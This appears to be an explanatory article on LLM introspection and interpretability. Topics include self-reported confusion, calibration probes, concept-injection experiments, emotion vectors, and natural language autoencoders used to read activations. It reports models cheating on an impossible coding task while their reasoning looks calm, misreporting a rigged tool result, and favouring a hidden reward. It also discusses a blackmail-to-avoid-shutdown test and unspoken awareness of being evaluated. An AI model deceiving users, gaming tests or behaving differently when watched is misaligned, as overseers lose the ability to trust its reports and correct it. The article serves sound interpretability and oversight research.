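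- The sentence may simply be typical. People often write it at this point in an argument, and a model trained on their conversations has learned to do the same. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording around a problem while the problem stays the same.
- The model's answers may vary. Anyone can check this by asking the question repeatedly.
- The model's activations may contain a signal that predicts errors. A probe can find such a signal, but it takes an intervention to show that the signal affects what the model writes.
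- The model may feel confused, as a person does. None of the experiments below can establish this. At most they show which internal states cause the words.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model can sound certain but give a different answer on every run, or write "I'm confused" and then give the same correct answer in all 20 runs.

### Asking the same question twenty times

To measure how much a model's answers vary, someone can ask a question 20 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "1927" and "it happened in 1927" count as the same answer. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

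$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If 20 answers fall into three groups by meaning, with 10, 6 and 4 answers, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The highest possible value for three meanings is 1.10, which three equal groups would give. If all 20 answers agree, the entropy is 0. The model may write "I'm confused" in either case, so a single conversation doesn't show whether its answers would vary.

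The entropy also depends on how someone groups the answers. If the group of 6 and the group of 4 mean the same thing, it falls to 0.69. An ambiguous question can produce high entropy even in a model that has learned all the relevant facts. An entropy of 0 doesn't mean the answer is right, since a model can repeat one mistake 20 times, as the more consistent models did with the medical errors that Mancoridis and Hitzig collected.

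### Stated confidence and internal signals

In most research on internal uncertainty, models give a number instead of a phrase like "I'm confused", because a number is easy to score. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right, but usually fewer are. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained to forecast events. Forecasts it gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 came true 44% of the time. A probe on the model's activations had a calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual frequency) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

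Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in three families of small open models. They asked each question 50 times and recorded how often the model was right. Then they trained a probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

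Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express it. The angle between the two probes' directions is weak support for this on its own, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers trained the probes on different prompts. Their steering experiment is better evidence that stated confidence can change independently of ability. When they added the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B at different strengths, its average stated confidence on maths questions ranged from 18% to 86%. In these runs, the model only rated its confidence and didn't solve the questions.

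It is also unclear what the accuracy probe detects, since researchers train it with an answer key that the model never receives. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it without retraining after the user replied. Its reading changed with the answer the model kept, which suggests it partly measured commitment to an answer.

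*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer predicted the model's stated confidence, and that internal confidence signals drove its decisions to decline a question. But the same activations were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with a signal like this could report it accurately by saying "I'm not sure" and still give its user little idea of whether the answer is right.

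*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) may be the closest of these studies to ordinary confusion. Researchers corrupted the input to a computation that the model was carrying out. Probes could detect the bad input from the model's internal state, but the model's stated confidence mostly depended on whether the output looked plausible.

### A tool that promised relief

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether reports of distress respond to wording alone. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. The models were not told that the task was impossible. With every action, they had to briefly describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

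In one condition the models could also use a tool called "reset_state", described as recommended for "elevated processing strain" and as restoring a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, a tool called "check_status" reported that the system was working normally. Szeider ran each model ten times in each condition and compared the rating given when a model used the tool with the rating at its next action.

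Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the relief tool was used (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39). In one case, Claude's description of its state changed from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". No model completed the task.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief tool, with instruction to ignore its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | too few uses |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | never used |
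| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

GPT-5.1 had little room to improve because its ratings averaged about 2 when it used the tool. The difference between its two tools was too small to distinguish from chance.

The last column shows a further test in which Szeider told the models that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. One unusual run inflates Gemini's figure, but the plain average over its uses was −1.71. Claude stopped using the tool. So, at least for Gemini and Grok, the effect is not just the models following whatever instruction they receive.

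Szeider also varied the tool's description and its reply separately. The relief description with a neutral reply lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version. The relief reply with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1 and a smaller effect on Grok, but worked just as well on Gemini. These tests don't fully separate the effect of the description from that of the reply, because the plainer description still promised "a fresh start".

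The models chose when to use the tools, and if they used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. The neutral tool only partly controls for this, since its description gave a model under strain no reason to use it. But Claude's average rating over whole sessions was also lower with the relief tool available (3.01) than with the neutral one (3.65), which the timing of its choices can't easily explain.

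Szeider's own, more important caveat is that the experiment cannot show whether the models were reporting a real change. A patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may be reporting accurately, because expecting relief can reduce pain. Likewise, the tool's description might have changed something inside the models, which they then reported accurately. It is also possible that nothing relevant changed and the models wrote what fits a story about relief. Szeider could not look inside the models because they were available only through their companies' interfaces.

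On either reading, the ratings are a bad guide to how the task is going. But Szeider's general criterion, that a faithful report should change only when the task does, seems too strict for reports of distress. A person may feel less frustrated after a cup of tea even if the work is no further along. If a model says "I'm confused" and then, after a meaningless message about recalibration, says that everything is clear, we should not conclude that it now understands the problem, or that both reports were empty.

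### Emotion features in Claude

If wording can change an internal state that models report, that state should be visible in their activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction in the activations, or "emotion vector".

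The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

Internal emotion features can also affect one kind of self-report, a model's stated preferences. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, and added an emotion vector while it read some of the options. Claude chose those options more often with the "blissful" vector and less often with the "hostile" one.

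Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, describes a situation much like Szeider's. Claude had to write a program that met an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a shortcut had passed the tests. Artificially adding this vector made the model cheat more. In some of those runs its reasoning was calm and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the state that was making it more likely to cheat.

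This makes the placebo reading of Szeider's result more plausible but doesn't confirm it. A model can contain a state that rises with failure and affects what it does, but nobody has yet reported whether the "desperate" vector falls when a model uses the relief tool. Testing that would be the natural next experiment.

An active emotion vector may also represent the emotion of someone other than the model. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from stories about other people, and the "desperate" vector also became active when Claude read a desperate email from a company executive. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting activity corresponding to a mood, though the model can look back at emotion features from earlier in the text. If a model says it has been confused for the whole conversation, it may be drawing on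 those earlier features or writing what a person would write. The researchers also stress that the vectors do not imply any subjective experience.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

With most self-reports, nobody knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by putting a known concept into a model and asking whether the model noticed. The work first appeared in October 2025 and used several Claude models.

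1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On some trials, add the bread vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On the others, add nothing.

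A trial counted as a success only if the model's reply was coherent, said yes, named the concept correctly and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If a researcher ran 1,000 trials and injected a concept in half of them, the model would correctly report about 100 of the 500 injections and raise at most about 15 false alarms, so a "yes" would be right at least 87% of the time. A "no" would be much less informative. If the other 400 injected trials all ended in "no", the chance of an injection after a "no" would fall only from 50% to about 45%. Some of those replies would be incoherent, or would say yes but name the wrong concept, so the true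 figure would be somewhat lower.

The correct reports are evidence of some access to internal states because the model couldn't have inferred the injection from the text or from its own reply. The text is the same on both kinds of trial and doesn't contain the word "bread", and the model hasn't yet written the word when it reports noticing something. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness: the report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. The experiment provides good evidence for the first three, but Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the last is only indirect.

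A vector might also just push the model towards saying yes, whatever the question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. Other models need separate checks, because *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injection mostly creates a general tendency to say yes.

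Even a successful report can contain confabulation, a confident, specific statement that isn't based on what it supposedly describes. When Opus 4.1 correctly named a concept, it often added that the thought felt intrusive or too intense, but nothing in the experiment supports those details.

Lindsey also asked a question closer to everyday conversation, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment. Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and in 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 injected trials suggested that it had noticed the injected concept, so a "yes" to this vaguer question is much weaker evidence than a "yes" in the main experiment. Models usually write "I'm confused" without being given an explanation like that either, which makes it more like a "yes" to the vaguer question.

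### Noticing that something happened, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At each model's best layer, detection reached 53.9% of usable replies for Qwen3-235B and 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, again with no false alarms. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of the 4,733 cases in which Qwen named a specific wrong concept, 3,542 were "apple".

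When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could sense roughly what the concept was, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Wrong guesses also came early in the reply, at about the twelfth word, while right ones often came later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's well-known account of human introspection, in which people also invent explanations for what went on in their minds.

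The controls give reason for caution. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported its own injections more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but many of the yes answers come from the injection making the model more likely to agree with strange suggestions.

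Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detection may just be a response to anything irregular. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate option, the models still couldn't tell it apart from injection.

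This seems to me a serious objection only to the strongest claims.

A person can notice that something is off without knowing whether a drug or a conversation caused it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor of internal states might detect those states without identifying their source. More fundamentally, they argue that a very simple rule could pass the test. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became unusually large would detect injections reliably, but few people would say it was aware of its own state.

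In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against such a simple rule. They showed three open models ten labelled words, added a concept vector at one word or at none, and asked which word they had altered. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the models could not get clues from their own text. On average, the models picked the right word in 44% to 66% of trials with an added vector, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size produced results below chance, so the models weren't just responding to size. Putting the concept's name into the text without adding the vector didn't produce the effect either.

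The scores overstate the model's ability, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Llama 3.1 8B also picked a word in more than a third of the trials where nothing had changed. The interventions are more informative. Zou and colleagues found one small group of attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that affects which word it names. When they reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer changes, even when the second group still carried the location. This traces a path from an altered activation to a report about it, but doesn't show whether the model represents the state as its own.

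### When a model denies having a state

Models also deny being in particular states, and training affects how often they do. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that before Gemma 3 27B was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Later training almost eliminated the false alarms but also suppressed the model's reports of real injections. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They traced the default "no" to a group of features that other features can switch off in response to an injection.

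The prompt also affects whether a model reports what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when nothing had been injected. After the model had read a document on how models might access their earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% with the injection and 0.8% without it. The middle layers contained a clear signal that faded in the last few layers. But the same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so providing it does not reliably help models report what they detect.

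*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the most extreme case. Earlier researchers had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added this direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them to choose what had changed from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials, although a probe inside the model could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The pain direction also affected behaviour. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion at least 80% of the time with the pain direction added, but no more than 29% with the sadness direction.

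"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Ferrara had a model complete the phrase "I feel:" under the direction's influence, the model wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never mentioned physical pain. That could explain why it didn't choose "pain", but not why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. After a little extra training, the smaller models reported the state correctly on every new task, so the information was available to them.

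Together with Lindsey's results, this means that neither "I'm confused" nor "I'm fine" is enough evidence by itself. How informative either report is depends on the model, its training, the question, and whether anyone has measured how often the model gives the same report when nothing has changed.

None of this settles whether a model feels anything. Lindsey makes no claim about experience. Experiments on the J-space, a part of the activations that a few words at a time can describe, have the same limit, even if removing it changes how a model describes experience. Inferring felt experience from a report that depends on an internal state requires a theory of consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald mention the higher-order thought theory, on which access to one's own states may be enough for experience. Someone who holds that theory has reason to treat successful injection reports as relevant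 evidence, but someone who thinks, like Searle, that running a program is never enough does not, however accurate the reports become.

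## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

A model that answers "nothing has changed" after an injection may do so only because its training taught it to deny having unusual states. Researchers can instead train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced Anthropic's method for this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from that code, which in an NLA is ordinary text.

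### How the two models learn to translate

An NLA is a pair of language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study (the target). The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

1. **Record an activation.** The researchers run the target on some text and copy the residual stream at one position and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.
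2. **Describe it.** The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers put the activation in the placeholder's position. The verbaliser never sees the text that the target was reading.
3. **Rebuild it.** The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the recorded one, reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original.
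4. **Train both.** Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to predict the original activations from those descriptions.

Training can't start at step 1 with plain copies of the target, because a verbaliser that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

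If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $h$ an activation, the joint training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of a very lazy reconstructor, which ignores the description and always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$:

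$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If the baseline reconstructor's average error is 0.50 and the trained one's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

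Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variation is missing from the reconstruction, and a small part of an activation can decide an answer.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The warm start and a penalty for straying from its style keep the descriptions in English. The two models could still develop a private code in which ordinary words carry extra information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the usual meaning of the words.

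### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles are an older way to get text from activations. An oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers the question. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know. For example, they might instruct a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer that the assistant is presenting such paradoxes.

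An activation oracle lets a researcher ask about a specific property that an NLA might not mention. But its training covers only properties for which someone has an answer key, and it can guess the answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the activations just before a model's answer scored 0.55 at predicting whether the answer would be A or B, where guessing scores 0.5.

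An NLA gets no question that could hint at the answer. This helped when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, because it would have been hard to think of the right question for an oracle beforehand. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only obvious hint in the message, and well before the reply began. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data.

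### The tool that returned 492

In another case from Opus 4.6's safety testing, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The model's instructions said that the user could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's answer.

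A reader of the conversation can see that the tool did not return 491 and that the model's report is therefore false, but not why the model made it. The model might have calculated the answer beforehand, silently corrected the tool or set out to deceive the user. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later looked back at that stored answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the position where the model wrote the false report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

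To check this, they made an attribution graph, like the one for 36 + 59. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. Both the stored result and the tool's 492 influenced the answer it wrote, but the stored result influenced it more.

The graph strongly supports the account of where 491 came from, because it doesn't depend on anything the verbaliser wrote. The graph gives no comparable support for the claim about deception, which is based on the descriptions and where they appeared in the text.

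### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

An intervention can test whether the content of a description affects what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

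They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

They scaled this difference and added it to the model's own activation at the line break. The edit worked in about half of the runs, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

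The edit might have made the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference at one position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, even though the edit had not introduced the word "odd".

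They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards some outputs. The weaker reading seems right to me, especially since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

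### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. In a run where Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, its reasoning expressed no suspicion, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

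Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of runs of a test of destructive actions in programming, although the model never expressed any. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let their data be used for training.

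These rates depend on how the researchers count. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's replies and counted the transcript if a grader found awareness in any of them. If signs of awareness were spread evenly at random with probability $p$ at each position, a rate of 26% would mean

$$1 - (1-p)^{50} = 0.26,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.006, or 6 descriptions in 1,000. The 26% is therefore far from meaning that the model suspected a test a quarter of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

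Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so they changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary traffic. The measured rate was above 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
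- **Steering.** They made a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realistic wording.** They had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like real requests. A chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The rate stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

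Together, the three results make it hard to believe that the verbaliser mentions tests at random. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes just as a belief about being tested would. This matters in practice because a description counted as aware if it contained "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a familiar type of question without suspecting that anyone is testing it at that moment.

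In the blackmail simulation, the model sometimes stated that it suspected a test, which allowed a rare check of the NLA measure. The measure was lower than the rate of stated suspicion. The 50 sampled positions often missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, but even the descriptions from positions right next to that passage did not mention it. The lack of any mention of testing in an NLA's descriptions is therefore poor evidence that the model has no suspicion.

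### Good reconstructions with false sentences

An NLA is supposed to help people who can't rely on what a model writes about itself, but its output is also fluent text from a language model. The description that correctly mentioned the rabbit also included a false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Lin and Chanin host NLAs for two open models on the website Neuronpedia. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they call such confabulation a significant shortcoming and ask for tests that are hard to game.

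False claims about the text are easy to catch, since anyone can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such checks to find out which claims are more reliable. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later study of the method, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it might get the subject right but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby positions were also more likely to be true.

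Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and tries to confirm important findings by other methods. This is sensible, but themes are also the easiest thing to guess from the prompt. The same verbaliser writes every description and may make the same mistake about similar activations, so repeated claims don't independently confirm each other. All these figures are for claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was planning or believed.

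A false description can lead to a good reconstruction, just as a librarian can find *Moby-Dick* for someone who asks for "the long cookbook about a white whale". Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a two-part description of the kind an NLA might produce. It first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then interprets it as a decision to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough to identify the activation. The interpretation is a claim about what the activation does, which reconstruction doesn't test. If the interpretation changes the reconstruction at all, it gets credit for moving the result closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

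Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat related to truth. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false claims unrelated to it. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected if the score rewards closeness to the activation.

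The experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how weak the connection with truth can be. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. (Claude still tended to quote the last word correctly.)

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
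| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two ended with nearly the same FVE, although one was about ten times as accurate as the other, and the joint training had made the normal NLA less accurate. The researchers suggest that a few true fragments, such as the last word, may account for most of the reconstruction, or that the false claims vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn. The percentages may not apply to Claude, because the researchers used a small model and little training data, and their normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's. But the comparison shows that a high FVE is possible with almost no true sentences.

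Training removed material that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, the sentence disappeared from the verbaliser's descriptions within 100 rounds of joint training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early result from a similar method that Slava Chalnev developed independently. The method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

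Training can reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 score the checkable claims in each description. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the new one said only that the event was probably at a university. Adding the reward for just 50 rounds at the end made the claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness. But claims about the model's inner state did not affect this reward, since the judge could not check them.

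More training on reconstruction does not reliably solve the problem. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how a model had solved maths problems and what period an author had written in.

### What a reader of the prompt could have written

A description can be true without giving a researcher any new information. For example, anyone with the recipe could write that the text is a recipe and that an ingredient comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main tests of information in the descriptions. Those tests can show that an NLA improves during training, but not that it reveals anything that couldn't be inferred from the input.

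Earlier translation methods had this problem too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of them on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method, with access to activations, averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B and 61% on Ministral 8B, while the same models averaged 64% and 68% when given only the text and the question. When the verbaliser knew facts that the target did not, it often answered from its own knowledge.

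The Qwen experiment suggests that a reader with only the text could achieve much of an NLA's reconstruction score. After the normal warm start, the reconstructor could rebuild activations with an FVE of 0.61 from guesses Claude had made from the text alone. Joint training raised this only to 0.70. The gap may be larger for other models, since Anthropic's warm starts scored much lower.

Some of the published discoveries could also be guessed from the behaviour alone. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour in four of the NLA case studies, without the explanation, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which had both finished training before the NLA paper appeared. They asked each model for five hypotheses. For the rigged tool, both models proposed the stored answer as their first guess in all ten attempts. For the Russian reply, Opus 4.1 put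 the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. For the rhyme, the correct idea was among the first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts, though the models may have read about it, since Anthropic had published the original finding in 2025. Both the guesses and the NLA descriptions still need to be checked.

How much can be inferred from the text also depends on which model reads it. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had but could not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from either source. A stronger model reading the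 text can therefore replace the NLA for a small model, but for the strongest models there may be no stronger model to use.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether NLAs help explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of a function call, `randomNum(10, 2)`, as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1, so the names had caused most of the errors. The researchers collected many such cases and asked Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some conditions, access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a list of active features.

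None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two target models, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the output described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood also reports that an NLA's output can mention an influence without indicating whether that influence changed the outcome.

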